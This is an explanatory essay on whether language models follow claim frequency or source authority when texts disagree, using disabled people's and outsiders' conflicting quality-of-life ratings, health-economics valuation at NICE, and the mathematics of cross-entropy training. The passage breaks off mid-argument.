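# Whether language models weight conflicting perspectives by frequency or by source authority

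## Insiders, outsiders and the disability paradox

What a language model writes about a group of people depends partly on who wrote the text it was trained on. Members of the group often describe it differently from outsiders. Where they disagree, a model could repeat the more common claim or the claim from the more respected source. It could also learn to give more weight to people with first-hand knowledge. Which of these happens is an empirical question, and it has some practical importance because people now ask models about illness and disability.

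Suppose someone asks a model what life is like after a spinal cord injury that has paralysed all four limbs. Few people have such an injury, so most of the text on the subject almost certainly comes from people who do not, such as doctors, relatives, journalists and the staff who write hospital websites. What they write is outsider commentary, however expert or affectionate they are. Insider testimony is the first-person report of people who live with the condition or belong to the group in question.

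Insiders and outsiders disagree sharply about whether life with a disability is a good one. *Facts About Disability and 'Quality of Life'* (Gill, 1999), a fact sheet that the campaign group Not Dead Yet compiled with Gill's advice, cites a 1994 survey by Gerhart and colleagues in which 86% of people with high-level quadriplegia (paralysis of all four limbs) rated their quality of life as average or better. Only 17% of emergency doctors, nurses and technicians thought theirs would be if they acquired quadriplegia. Not Dead Yet chose evidence to support its case, but the figures come from a medical journal.

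### What disabled people report and what others expect

Albrecht and Devlieger (1999) named this divergence in *The disability paradox*. They held semi-structured interviews with 153 people with disabilities. Of those whose disability was moderate to serious, 54.3% reported an excellent or good quality of life. The paradox is that many people with serious disabilities report a good quality of life, while most observers assume they have a poor one. The finding is sometimes overstated in retelling. Nearly half of the same respondents did not call their quality of life good. Whether or not they did, respondents linked their quality of life to a balance of body, mind and spirit, and to their relationships with the people around them.

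The interviews cover the insiders' half of the paradox. Doctors are an obvious group to ask for the outsiders' half, because they write about disability and make decisions that depend on it. In *Physicians' Perceptions Of People With Disability And Their Health Care*, Iezzoni, Rao and colleagues (2021) surveyed US physicians in seven specialties and received 714 completed forms, a response rate of 61%. They asked how the overall quality of life of people with "significant disability" compares, in general, with that of people without disability. On a five-point scale from "a lot better" to "a lot worse", 82.4% of physicians chose "a little worse" or "a lot worse". Merging those two answers matters because "a little worse" may well be right on average for some conditions, as data from patients themselves indicate, whereas the same data cast doubt on "a lot worse".

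The comparison is sharper when both groups use the same scale. In *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005) recruited 49 people with kidney failure who had their blood filtered by a machine (dialysis) three times a week. They matched each patient with a healthy person of the same sex and race and of similar age and education. All 98 carried a handheld computer for a week. It beeped at random times during the day, and they rated their mood just before the beep from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant).

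The patients averaged 0.70 and the healthy people 0.83, both well on the pleasant side of neutral. The difference was not statistically significant, and the study had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.23, so any true difference is probably small. At the end of the week, the healthy participants read a description of life on dialysis and estimated how they would feel living that way. Their average estimate was −0.38, which is on the unpleasant side of neutral and well below the patients' actual average.

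Two features of the sample could have raised the patients' average mood. Only 35% of the patients approached agreed to take part, and every participant had been on dialysis for at least three months. The researchers could check for bias from the low participation rate because some patients who declined the study filled in a short questionnaire. They rated their typical mood at 0.74, close to the participants' average. The lack of newer patients is a real limitation, since the first weeks of treatment may be much worse.

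The size of the gap varies across other conditions. Riis and colleagues also cite a 1978 study in which Sackett and Torrance asked people to rate quality of life on dialysis. *Decision-making strategies*, a review of medical choice, gives Boyd and colleagues' figures for colostomy, an operation that diverts the bowel to an opening in the abdomen. In *Are They Really That Happy?*, Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues (2008) studied lung disease and diabetes by comparing healthy people's ratings of a short description with the self-ratings of patients who said their own condition resembled it.

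| Condition | Measure | People with the condition | People without it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadriplegia | Share reporting, or expecting, average or better quality of life | 86% | 17% | Gill |
| Dialysis | Quality of life, 0 to 1 | 0.56 | 0.39 | Riis and colleagues |
| Dialysis | Mood, −2 to 2 | 0.70 | −0.38 | Riis and colleagues |
| Colostomy | Quality of life, 0 to 1 | 0.92 | 0.80 | *Decision-making strategies* |
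| Lung disease | Quality of life, 0 to 100 | 72.3 | 54.4 | Lacey and colleagues |
| Diabetes | Quality of life, 0 to 100 | 75.9 | 63.6 | Lacey and colleagues |

In the lung and diabetes study, patients still rated their own quality of life lower than people with neither disease rated theirs. The averages were 73.0 for all the lung patients, 78.5 for all the diabetes patients and 82.7 for people with neither disease. In *Disability, Quality of Life, and Vitalism in End-of-Life Care*, the bioethicist Stahl (2025) writes that disabled people rate their quality of life similarly to people without disabilities. That is roughly right for mood on dialysis but somewhat too strong for lung disease. The evidence better supports the claim that insiders report some loss in several conditions and outsiders imagine a much larger one.

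Fellinghauer, Reinhardt and colleagues (2012), in *Explaining the disability paradox*, used the answers of 18,760 people in the 2007 Swiss Health Survey to build a network of 20 variables. The network links two variables only if they remain associated after accounting for all the others. It has no direct link between impairment and self-rated health. Every path between them runs through circumstances such as social support, marriage and paid work, and then through limits on everyday activities such as dressing or shopping. On this account the paradox largely disappears, because an impairment lowers a person's sense of health only where circumstances make it limit what that person can do.

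The Swiss data are weak support for such a general conclusion. They come from a single point in time, so they cannot show whether poor circumstances make an impairment disabling or the impairment produces the poor circumstances. People rated their health, which is only one part of quality of life. The list of impairments also included conditions far milder than quadriplegia, such as poor sleep, lack of energy and a body mass index above 30, so about 70% of the sample had at least one.

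In *An investigation of the longitudinal trajectory patterns of health-related quality of life*, Hashmi, Keating and colleagues (2024) repeatedly measured 3,724 Australians who reported a disability in 2011, for up to ten years, and grouped them by how their scores changed over time. About 33% stayed high and 36.5% stayed low. Another 18.9% started at a moderate level and improved, while 11.6% started near the top and declined. The relative risk of being in the low group rather than the high one was about six times as high with psychosocial disability and about three and a half times as high with physical disability. People with higher incomes were less likely to be in the low group.

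The 36.5% figure is based on an index that researchers compute from answers about physical functioning, limits on daily roles, social functioning, pain, mental health and vitality. It is not the share of disabled people who say that their lives are bad. Someone who cannot climb stairs loses points on the index however content they are. The study does show how much insiders differ in their health and functioning, and that poverty and type of disability account for part of the difference.

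Interviews show a similar spread in how people judge their own health. Mavaddat, Sadler and colleagues (2021) interviewed 28 stroke survivors for *What underlies the difference between self-reported health and disability after stroke?* Eight called their health good or excellent despite significant disability. Seven called theirs fair or poor despite having hardly any disability, and they spoke more of pain, tiredness and worry about recovery. A model that learned to repeat "disabled people are happy" would misdescribe insider testimony too.

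### Why the ratings differ

Some explanations of the gap attribute the error to outsiders. One is the focusing illusion, in which people estimating the effect of a single change focus on what would be different and forget what would stay the same. A healthy person who imagines paralysis thinks of the wheelchair and the stairs, but leaves out friends, music and television. Riis and colleagues consider this the less plausible explanation, based on two earlier experiments. Graham (2021), in *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, still treats it as a possibility.

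The evidence is better for the explanation that people underestimate adaptation. People who become disabled find new ways of doing things, and many also change their goals and find purpose elsewhere. Healthy people seem not to foresee the extent of these changes. The dialysis study directly supports this, as does an experiment by Ubel, Jepson and Loewenstein described in *Decision-making strategies*. People's estimates moved closer to those of patients when the researchers drew their attention to how they might adapt. In the focus groups in *Hypothetical versus experienced health state valuation*, members of the public found it hard to picture ill health from written descriptions, and those who found it easier had often been through something similar.

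The patients on dialysis also underestimated how much they had adapted. Riis and colleagues asked them what their mood would be if they had never had kidney trouble, and their average answer was 1.16, well above the 0.83 that healthy people actually recorded. Insiders are not reliable forecasters either. In *Accuracy of Expected Symptoms and Subsequent Quality of Life Measures*, people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition, predicted their emotions and breathlessness over the next two years, and on average the predictions were too optimistic.

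Mood readings also cannot settle how to judge adaptation. Almost all the people with chronic bowel disease in *The body as an obstacle and the "other"* called their life good, but some seemed to have lowered their expectations of it. One may regard that as wisdom, or as a loss that the person no longer notices. Riis and colleagues allow that meaning, achievement and identity matter to people apart from mood. Pols and Limburg (2015), in *A Matter of Taste?*, go further and argue that researchers do not agree on what "quality of life" means. The people with motor neurone disease they studied judged the same feeding tube very differently, and their views changed as the illness progressed.

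Other explanations attribute the error to insiders. Patients might exaggerate their well-being to please their caregivers or keep up their own spirits. The dialysis study gives this little support. Before the week began, patients put their typical mood at 0.78, and at the end they recalled the week as 0.70, exactly what they had recorded. Healthy participants underestimated their own mood, recalling 0.60 after a week that had averaged 0.83. If people understate their own happiness, they may also understate everyone else's, which would account for a small part of the gap.

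Patients may use the rating scale differently from healthy people, an explanation that would weaken insider testimony more than any other. A patient who answers 70 out of 100 may mean "good for someone in my situation". If so, patients and healthy people might see the illness the same way but give it different numbers, and there would be no disagreement for a person or a model to resolve.

Lacey and colleagues tested this idea directly in a 2008 study. They asked 265 people with lung disease, 366 with diabetes and 456 with neither to rate 25 conditions and misfortunes, from dandruff to paralysis from the neck down, on a scale from 0 (a life no better than death) to 100 (an ideal life). Each patient group rated only its own illness higher than healthy people did, and also placed it higher in the ranking. The difference in ratings was barely significant for lung disease (p = 0.04 on a one-sided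 test) and clear for diabetes. Across the whole list, the three groups' ratings had the same average and spread. If patients had simply been using higher numbers, they would have rated everything higher and left the order unchanged.

So different use of the scale does not explain the gap for these two illnesses. The study did not compare paralysed people with the other participants, so any conclusion about whether scale use plays a part for paralysis is an extrapolation. Participants, most of whom were not paralysed, rated paralysis as bleak, with average scores of 32.3 for paraplegia and 15.5 for quadriplegia.

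Individual scores still need careful interpretation. In an earlier experiment, reported in *It must be awful for them* (2006), Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues asked lung patients and prospective jurors to rate mild and severe lung disease. When each person saw only one description, patients distinguished more sharply between mild and severe disease, with a gap of 29 points (70.3 and 41.6) compared with 16 for jurors (54.9 and 39.1). When participants saw five descriptions side by side, the gap for both groups together grew from 21 points to 54. The questionnaire's layout affected the ratings more than personal experience did, which is a reason to trust comparisons within a study over any single score.

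### Claim frequency and two kinds of authority

Three properties of a text could make a model follow it, and people conflate them in everyday talk of "reliable sources". Claim frequency is how often a claim appears, in the training text or in material the user supplies. Institutional authority is the credibility that comes from being a recognised body, such as a government office, newspaper or journal. First-person authority is the credibility that comes from having experienced what the text describes.

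A hospital leaflet on spinal cord injury has institutional authority but no first-person authority unless a patient wrote it, while a wheelchair user's personal blog has only first-person authority. Sources that combine the two are common. In *The Disability Paradox Explained*, on the Reeve Foundation's website, Rucker counts himself among disabled people and writes that many of them have a satisfying or excellent quality of life. He appeals both to peer-reviewed studies and to what disabled people confirm.

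In writing about disability, the more frequent view will often also be the one with institutional authority. Medical and official texts are usually outsider commentary, because few of the professionals who write them live with a serious disability. Of the 714 physicians in the survey by Iezzoni and colleagues, 25 needed an accommodation for a disability in order to do their job. Where those texts are also the most numerous, a model that describes quadriplegia as a tragedy may be weighting frequency, authority or both, and its answer alone cannot show which. Finding out requires separating the two, for instance by attributing the rarer claim to the more official source.

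The alignment has exceptions. The US National Council on Disability, a federal body, has stated that healthcare providers significantly undervalue life with a disability, and Stahl quotes its report at length. Albrecht and Devlieger's journal article reports disabled people's own answers. Such scholarship gives insider testimony institutional authority, although it is probably a small part of what is on the web about the subject.

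Counting claims has its own weakness, because texts copy one another. Stahl repeats the 82% figure from the physician survey, and so does Fiester (2025) in *Surrogate Wars*. Fiester presents it as a belief about people with spinal cord injuries, though the survey question concerned significant disability of any kind. A tally would count three statements, although all three come from one survey.

First-person authority is narrower than the word "insider" implies. In the 2008 study, lung patients rated diabetes just as healthy people did, and diabetes patients had no special view of lung disease. On this evidence, a blind person writing about paralysis is closer to an outsider. Patients also seem to be more reliable about their current lives than about their future or how life might have been, as the dialysis and lung patients' mistaken estimates indicate. Whether models give first-person accounts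 extra weight is a separate question from how much they deserve within these limits.

### Where a model meets the disagreement

A model can encounter the two views of spinal cord injury at several points. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training, it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast body of text. Ordinary pretraining does not label text by speaker, so the model can infer that a sentence about paralysis comes from a paralysed person only from the surrounding words.

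Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further on a smaller, chosen set of text. A hospital might use its own leaflets, and a researcher might use interviews with patients. Because the set is small, an experimenter can control who appears to speak in it and how often each claim occurs.

Post-training turns a pretrained model into an assistant with particular manners and norms. Developers may, for example, train it to use respectful language about disability. This can change the tone of an answer without changing much of what the model learned in pretraining about how paralysed people live, so a courteous answer is weak evidence of whether it reflects the insiders' view or the outsiders'.

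A knowledge conflict arises when texts, or a text and what the model has already learned, give incompatible answers. A user might paste in a medical summary and a patient's account that contradict each other, or a single account that contradicts what the model learned in pretraining. Textbook cases concern facts with one right answer, such as the capital of a country. Quality of life is less clear-cut because part of the conflict disappears when each view is attributed to the people who hold it. It can be true both that most physicians expect a worse life with quadriplegia and that most people with quadriplegia report an average or better one. The claims contradict each other when the attribution is dropped, leaving "life with quadriplegia is bad" and "life with quadriplegia is good".

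## How much weight a minority of first-hand reports deserves

Suppose a reader finds 900 texts by outsiders that describe life with quadriplegia as bad, and 100 by paralysed people that mostly describe it as good. Whether the majority view should settle the matter depends on how independent the texts are, whether either group tends to err in one direction, and what the reader wants to know. Health economists have argued over a practical version of this problem for decades, because public bodies need a number for how bad an illness is and must choose whom to ask.

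### Why a head count misleads

Counting reports works well when each is a separate attempt to find out the truth, because some people judge too high and others too low, and their errors partly cancel. Errors cancel much less when reports share an origin, as when journalists work from the same press release, doctors learn from the same textbooks, or one hospital's website borrows from another's. The hundredth such text adds little, because a reader of the first ninety-nine could nearly have predicted it.

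Statisticians measure the loss with an effective sample size, which is the number of independent reports that would carry as much information as the correlated ones:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of reports and r is the correlation between the errors of any two of them. If each report has variance σ², the average of m independent reports has variance σ²/m, and the average of the n correlated reports has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. Setting these variances equal and solving for m gives the formula. The n reports count as n independent reports if r is 0 and as a single report if r is 1.

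Suppose that r is 0.1 among the outsiders' texts and 0.01 among the insiders':

- Outsiders: 900 / (1 + 899 × 0.1) = 900 / 90.9, or about 10.
- Insiders: 100 / (1 + 99 × 0.01) = 100 / 1.99, or about 50.

The 100 insider texts then carry about five times as much information as the 900 outsider texts. If both groups estimated the same thing equally well and without bias, the best weighted average would give insiders about five-sixths of the weight, although they wrote a tenth of the texts. Adding more outsider texts would hardly change this, because the effective sample size can never exceed 1/r. Even a million outsider texts would carry no more information than 10 independent ones.

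These correlations are illustrative, and changing them can change the result considerably. If r were 0.1 for insiders too, their 100 texts would count as about 9 independent ones, and the two groups would have almost equal weight. That could happen, since members of online forums pick up each other's phrases and campaign groups collect stories that support the campaign. There is still reason to expect a lower correlation among insiders, because each can draw on their own life, while many outsiders have only what others have written. A reader, or a model trained to discount relayed reports, would try to count such copies only once.

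Averaging more reports does not remove a bias they all share. Suppose that individual ratings on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 20 points. The average of 50 independent ratings then has a standard error of about 3 points. If every rater imagines the condition as 15 points worse than it is, the average will be about 15 points too low, and adding ratings will reduce the standard error but not the bias. The same is true of first-hand reports if the people who write them are mostly those who cope best. The formula therefore cannot be used to decide which group to believe without some view about which group has the larger bias.

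### The case for giving insiders more weight

People who live with a condition have direct access to their own mood, pain and daily routine, which outsiders have to infer. *Whom should we ask?* (Helgesson, Ernstsson et al., 2020) reviewed 82 articles with arguments about whether patients or the general public should rate how good or bad health states are. The most common argument for patients was that they know better what the state is like. *Well-Being After Severe Brain Injury* (Graham and Naci, 2021) defends the more modest claim that, even if self-reports are not fully reliable, the effect of health on well-being depends partly on how the person experiences it, so one has to judge it at least partly "from the inside".

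Insiders may also see differences that outsiders miss. One article in the review by Helgesson and colleagues gives the example of paralysis on one side of the body, with and without loss of language. Both sound terrible to a healthy person and the difference between them seems small, but being able to speak matters a great deal to someone living with either condition.

Standpoint epistemology extends the point from bodies to social positions. It holds that people's place in society affects what they can know, and that people with less power may notice things that others have no occasion to. A wheelchair user soon learns which stations lack a working lift and how officials treat someone who asks for help. Few standpoint theorists think that the position is enough by itself. Nancy Hartsock, in *The Feminist Standpoint* (1983), described a standpoint as something people achieve through struggle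 and analysis, and Alison Wylie, in *Why Standpoint Matters* (2003), rejected the idea that it brings automatic privilege. The theory gives a good reason to seek out disabled people's accounts, especially of social barriers, but less reason to believe any particular account.

In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker defined testimonial injustice as giving a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice. One of her main examples is the trial in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, where a white jury disbelieves a Black defendant despite the evidence. The jury wrongs the defendant and also reaches a false conclusion. The remedy is to give speakers the credibility that the evidence supports, which doesn't require believing whatever they say.

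Elizabeth Barnes applied this idea to disability in *The Minority Body* (2016). Many physically disabled people say their disability has not made their lives worse, and some say they value it. Other people often dismiss these statements as brave talk or coping, but take disabled people's complaints at face value. Barnes argues that this testimony is important evidence for a "mere-difference" view, on which physical disability does not by itself make a person worse off. On this view, a disability may still be bad for a particular person, or bad because of how society treats it. Barnes limits the argument to physical disability, so it does not directly support similar conclusions about depression or dementia.

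### Why insider testimony can mislead

The usual objection is that disabled people's preferences may be adaptive: they may have come to want only what they can have. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. In the debate that Helgesson and colleagues reviewed, the standard example is a happy slave, who may even prefer slavery to freedom although slavery harms the slave's real interests. If disability is similar, contentment is weak evidence that a disabled person's life is going well.

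Barnes replies that this reasoning assumes its conclusion. People distrust the slave's contentment because they have independent reasons to think slavery is bad. But whether disability is bad is the point in dispute, so outsiders cannot use their own low expectations as an independent reason. The same reasoning would have allowed a hostile majority to dismiss gay people who said they were happy.

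The reply rebuts the wholesale dismissal of disabled people's testimony, but some kinds of adaptation could still distort that testimony. Helgesson and colleagues draw on a list of kinds of adaptation by Menzel and colleagues. Some people gain new skills and activities, such as wheelchair sport for a paralysed cyclist, that improve their lives, so their higher ratings are accurate. Other people deny how limited they are or forget what full health allowed them to do, which makes their ratings less accurate. Lowered expectations are harder to classify. A rating of 80 out of 100 doesn't show which of these has happened.

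One way around the problem is to ask people about something other than contentment. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum's capability approach judges a life by what a person can do and be. *The Relative Impacts of Disease on Health Status and Capability Wellbeing* (Mitchell, Al-Janabi and colleagues, 2015) compared a standard health score with a capability score covering stability, attachment, autonomy, achievement and enjoyment. The study used answers from 5,248 people in four countries who were either healthy or had one of seven conditions.

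People with arthritis scored 1.24 standard deviations below healthy people on health but only 0.55 below on capability. For depression, the gaps were 1.26 and 1.22. Arthritis therefore looked less bad on the capability measure, which was designed to avoid relying on happiness, than on the health score. The capability measure only partly addresses the worry about adaptation, because people also reported their own capabilities and could have adapted their sense of what was possible.

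Some insiders have never known the alternative. A person born deaf can describe deafness but cannot compare it with hearing from experience. Brazier, Rowen and colleagues (2017) suggest in *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation* that someone with long-standing arthritis may find full health as hard to imagine as a healthy person finds illness. Most outsiders are no better placed, because they have known only life without the condition. People who became disabled as adults have known both, but they have to rely on memory to compare them.

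People who write about their condition online may also be atypical. Brazier and colleagues point out that those whose health has affected them most may be unable or unwilling to take part in surveys. In a Swedish survey of 46,169 people, only 0.1%, or roughly 46 people, reported the most severe level of mobility problems. Public writing probably has even larger gaps, because it takes energy, internet access and a wish to be read. It is hard to tell which way this biases the result, since contented people and people in a crisis both have reasons to write. In some cases no insider account exists. Wilkinson and Savulescu (2014), in *Disability, discrimination and death*, note that nobody can know exactly what life is like for a person who is unable to communicate. These problems don't make outsiders more accurate, but they are a reason to prefer surveys that sample insiders carefully over a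 collection of blogs.

Insiders also disagree, and they do not always report a better life than outsiders expect. *Hypothetical versus experienced health state valuation* describes data in which the public overestimated the effects of problems with mobility and self-care but underestimated those of anxiety and depression. A reader who listened to insiders would therefore become more optimistic about paralysis but less so about depression.

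In *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?*, Jyani, Prinja and colleagues (2023) found another exception in India. They asked 2,311 adults to rate descriptions of ill health, and people who were ill themselves gave the same descriptions lower ratings than healthy people did. The participants were imagining states that were mostly not their own, so the result is weak evidence about first-person authority, but it is evidence against assuming that experience of illness always makes people rate illness more favourably.

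### Whose values health bodies use

The dispute has practical consequences at NICE, the body that advises England's health service on which treatments are worth their cost. NICE's *Modular update* (2026), an assessment of how a change in method would affect equality, explains that NICE measures benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which combine how long people live with how good those years are. A year in full health counts as 1 QALY, and a year in a health state valued at 0.5 counts as half a QALY.

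Patients describe their health on the EQ-5D, a questionnaire covering mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The rules reproduced in NICE's *Modular update* require the values for how much each problem matters to come from a representative sample of the UK public rather than from the patients.

Devlin, Shah and colleagues (2017) used a common method for valuing health states, the time trade-off, in *Valuing health-related quality of life*. Interviewers asked members of the English public to imagine living for ten years in a given state and then dying. They then offered a shorter life in full health and varied its length until the two seemed equally good. If five years in full health seem as good as ten in the state, the state's value is 5/10, or 0.5. A value of 0 means the person considers the state as bad as being dead, and some people give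 values below that.

Several reasons favour asking the public. Devlin and colleagues describe the practice as reflecting a belief that the views of taxpayers and potential users of the health service should count. Some economists appeal to a "veil of ignorance", the idea that people who do not know which illness they will get are likely to choose fairly. Patients, by contrast, have an interest in making their own illness seem serious. Asking the public is also more practical, because the current questionnaire can describe 3,125 states and it would be hard to find enough people living in each of the severe ones.

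Helgesson and colleagues object that many of these reasons have no bearing on who judges an illness more accurately. Paying taxes may give people a right to help decide how the government spends the money, but it does not make them better judges of what an illness is like. The argument about self-interest does concern accuracy, but the evidence points against it, since patients often rate their health higher than the public does, which makes treatments to improve it look less valuable.

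The review concludes that experience is probably the more accurate source overall, but that the balance would change if there were evidence that patients are not better informed about their own condition. It acknowledges that one of its four authors had previously published a set of experience-based values. Sweden's Dental and Pharmaceutical Benefits Agency prefers values from people in the state concerned. These values are not pure reports of experience because, as Brazier and colleagues point out, a patient doing a time trade-off still has to imagine full health and an early death.

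Members of the public may not want the role that NICE gives them. The 30 focus group participants in *Hypothetical versus experienced health state valuation* were generally surprised that health bodies use imagined values. One compared it to asking people who have never driven a Porsche how it handles. Another proposed giving half the weight to the public, a quarter to patients and a quarter to carers and relatives. The groups were small, but their responses weaken the claim that using public values is what the public wants.

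The choice of whose values to use can help or harm patients, depending on the treatment. In the dialysis example from the previous section, patients valued life on dialysis at 0.56 and people without kidney failure valued it at 0.39. A treatment that gives someone ten more years on dialysis is worth 5.6 QALYs using the patients' value and 3.9 using the outsiders'. A treatment that replaces ten years on dialysis with ten in full health is worth 4.4 QALYs using the patients' value and 6.1 using the outsiders'. Using the outsiders' lower value therefore makes keeping dialysis patients alive look less worthwhile and curing them look more worthwhile.

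Public values also vary with when and how researchers collect them. In a UK set based on data from the early 1990s, the worst possible health state had a value of −0.594, and about a third of all states counted as worse than being dead. In Devlin and colleagues' set, the worst state had a value of −0.285, and only 5.1% of states were worse than dead. NICE did not recommend using that set. Lamb (2026) reports in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* that NICE confirmed in August 2026 that it would adopt a newer UK set.

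NICE's assessment estimates the likely effects of that change from 39 past decisions. All 17 decisions about cancer medicines became more favourable on cost. All 11 about medicines for other conditions that improve life without extending it became less favourable. NICE accepts that the change is likely to have a "disproportionate adverse impact" on some disabled people, and it plans to brief its committees about this. It argues for the change partly on the grounds that the new values more accurately reflect what society currently prefers. The values could accurately reflect public preferences and still be wrong about life with a disability, if the public is wrong about it.

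Even a correct value for quality of life with a disability would not settle how to allocate treatment. Wilkinson and Savulescu agree that non-disabled people's views of disability are often too negative, but they argue that quality of life should still matter when a hospital cannot save everyone. They say that if two treatments would save the same baby and one would leave the child with cerebral palsy, a doctor should choose the other, however good life with cerebral palsy can be. They extend this reasoning to choices between patients when the difference in benefit is large. The philosopher Dan Brock, whom they quote, objects that this conflicts with the equal moral worth of persons, a disagreement that more testimony about how disabled people feel would not resolve.

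### What first-hand experience can establish

People with a condition are usually better witnesses than outsiders to how it feels and which parts of it are hardest to live with. Each can report only their own experience, however, so even a claim about how the group feels, such as that most paralysed people are content, needs a survey. First-hand experience is weaker evidence about causes, prevalence and the effects of treatment. Someone whose fatigue began after an infection knows the order of events but not whether the infection caused the fatigue. A forum full of people with the same side effect does not show how common it is. People often seek treatment when their symptoms are at their worst, so those who get better afterwards might have improved without it.

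| Question about spinal cord injury | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| What does daily life feel like? | Accounts by people with the injury | Those who write may not be typical |
| How many of them are content with their lives? | A survey of a representative sample of them | The people worst affected may not answer |
| How does life compare with life before the injury? | People injured as adults, ideally asked both before and after | Few studies can question people before an injury, and memory is unreliable |
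| How common is the injury? | Hospital records and registries | Records may be incomplete |
| Does a treatment reduce pain? | A controlled trial in which patients rate their pain | The trial may not measure what matters most to patients |

The division between claims about experience and claims about medical fact does not exactly match the one between insiders and outsiders. A painkiller trial depends on patients' own reports of pain, and a paralysed doctor may have both kinds of knowledge. A single text can also contain both kinds of claim. If a man with quadriplegia writes that he enjoys his life and that a supplement restored some feeling in his hands, he is an excellent source on whether he enjoys his life but a poor one on what caused the improvement. A hospital leaflet may be reliable on the risk of infection but not on whether its readers will find life worth living.

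## What next-word training does with disagreement

When two texts conflict, ordinary pretraining has the model predict both, one token at a time, and adjusts it to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. Nothing in this process indicates which text is correct, so what the model learns about a disputed matter depends on how training scores its predictions.

### The loss and what minimises it

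The score is the cross-entropy loss. At each position in a text, the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really follows. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.61. For a text of T tokens, the loss is the average over all positions:

L = −(1/T) Σ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

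Here wₜ is the token at position t, and the tokens before it are its context.

Suppose that one context occurs many times in training and that a fraction f(w) of those occurrences continue with the token w. The average loss in that context splits into two parts:

−Σ f(w) log p(w) = H(f) + D(f‖p)

H(f), the entropy, measures how unpredictable the text is, and changing the model cannot reduce it. D(f‖p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the real frequencies. It is zero when the two match and positive otherwise, so the loss is lowest when the model reproduces the frequencies exactly. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) gives this argument and adds that we cannot expect real training to reach the optimum.

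Suppose a passage has two possible continuations. If a fraction f of texts continue with "bad" and the model gives "bad" a probability of q, the average loss is −f log q − (1 − f) log(1 − q). Its slope, −f/q + (1 − f)/(1 − q), is zero only at q = f, so the loss is lowest when the model's probability matches the fraction of texts. When f is 0.83, a model that gives "bad" a probability of 0.83 has a loss of 0.456. A model that gives it 0.5 has a loss of 0.693, and one that gives it 0.99 has a loss of 0.791. The loss is highest at 0.99 because the other 17% of texts then carry a heavy penalty.

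The training loss is computed over tokens, but people disagree about claims, and one claim can be worded in many ways. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled repeated answers to the same questions and grouped those that meant the same thing. They called a model calibrated if, for example, among questions where 70% of its answers agreed in meaning, the shared answer was right about 70% of the time. Models that had only been through pretraining were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Calibration broke down after post-training with reinforcement learning, or when models wrote out their reasoning first. The questions had right answers, so the study did not measure whether models match the frequency of opinions. Its results make it plausible that pretrained models match how often claims appear in their training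 data, but less safe to assume that the assistants people use do the same.

Even pretrained models match some frequencies better than others. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, trained small networks on text generated from known word frequencies, so that they could compare each prediction with the truth. Among contexts that occurred equally often, the networks learned word frequencies less accurately for those that allowed more continuations. They wrongly assigned probability to words that never followed the context. Two larger models showed the same pattern when compared on natural text. If first-person accounts of a condition are rarer and more varied than outsider commentary, a model will probably learn them less accurately.

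The way software picks words from the probabilities can add a further distortion. Software that samples in proportion to the probabilities would produce "bad" 83% of the time, but software that always takes the most probable word would produce it every time. Han, Hu and Zhang (2026) argue in *LLM Biases* that transformers, the type of network behind current language models, can themselves magnify small differences in frequency, although their analysis covers only product recommendation systems.

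### Nine hundred outsiders and one hundred insiders

Suppose that 90% of the previous section's 900 outsider texts call life with quadriplegia bad, and 20% of its 100 insider texts do. That makes 810 outsider texts and 20 insider texts, or 830 out of 1,000. If nothing in the context indicates who is speaking, the model minimizes its loss by giving "bad" a probability of 83%.

Copying does not lower this figure. The weights from the earlier calculation of effective sample size would give about 32%, but the cross-entropy loss does not correct for copying. Developers usually remove duplicate documents, but a journalist's paraphrase of a press release still counts in full as a separate document.

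A clear sign of the speaker changes the answer completely. After "I have been paralysed for ten years, and my life is", the relevant frequency is the insiders' own, and the best prediction for "bad" is 20%. After a phrase that only outsiders use, it is 90%. In general, if a fraction w of the texts with a given context come from insiders, the best prediction is

P(bad) = 0.2w + 0.9(1 − w)

With no cue, w is 0.1 and the formula again gives 83%. So frequency across all the text determines the answer only when the context contains no information about the speaker.

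Many insiders write about their condition without saying that they have it. Suppose only some of the 100 insider texts carry a recognisable cue, no outsider text carries it, and insiders with and without the cue hold the same views. The texts with the cue then form a separate context, and the remaining insider texts are pooled with all the outsider texts.

| Insider texts with a cue | "Bad" after the cue | "Bad" with no cue |
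|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 83.0% |
| 25 | 20% | 84.6% |
| 50 | 20% | 86.3% |
| 75 | 20% | 88.1% |
| 100 | 20% | 90.0% |

The last column rises because each insider text that gains a cue leaves the unmarked pool. If every insider text had a cue, insiders would have no influence on the unmarked answer. A user who asks "What is life with quadriplegia like?" specifies no speaker, so they would get only the outsiders' view. The calculation assumes that nothing the model learns from one context affects the other. Real models carry over some learning, so the cued texts might still moderate the unmarked answer, or even lead the model to give such speakers more weight.

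Cues can also be ambiguous. Novelists without a disability write first-person narrators who have one, and campaigners quote patients selectively. If the same cue appeared in 50 outsider texts and 50 insider texts, and the usual proportion of each group called life bad, the best prediction after the cue would be a 55% chance that the text calls life bad.

Using the cue lowers the loss, so training favours learning it. When every speaker is identifiable, the average loss on the disputed word falls by about a quarter, from 0.456 to 0.343. The cue does not have to state who is speaking. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) built an artificial world in which each text makes two factual claims, both correct in reliable texts and both random in unreliable ones.

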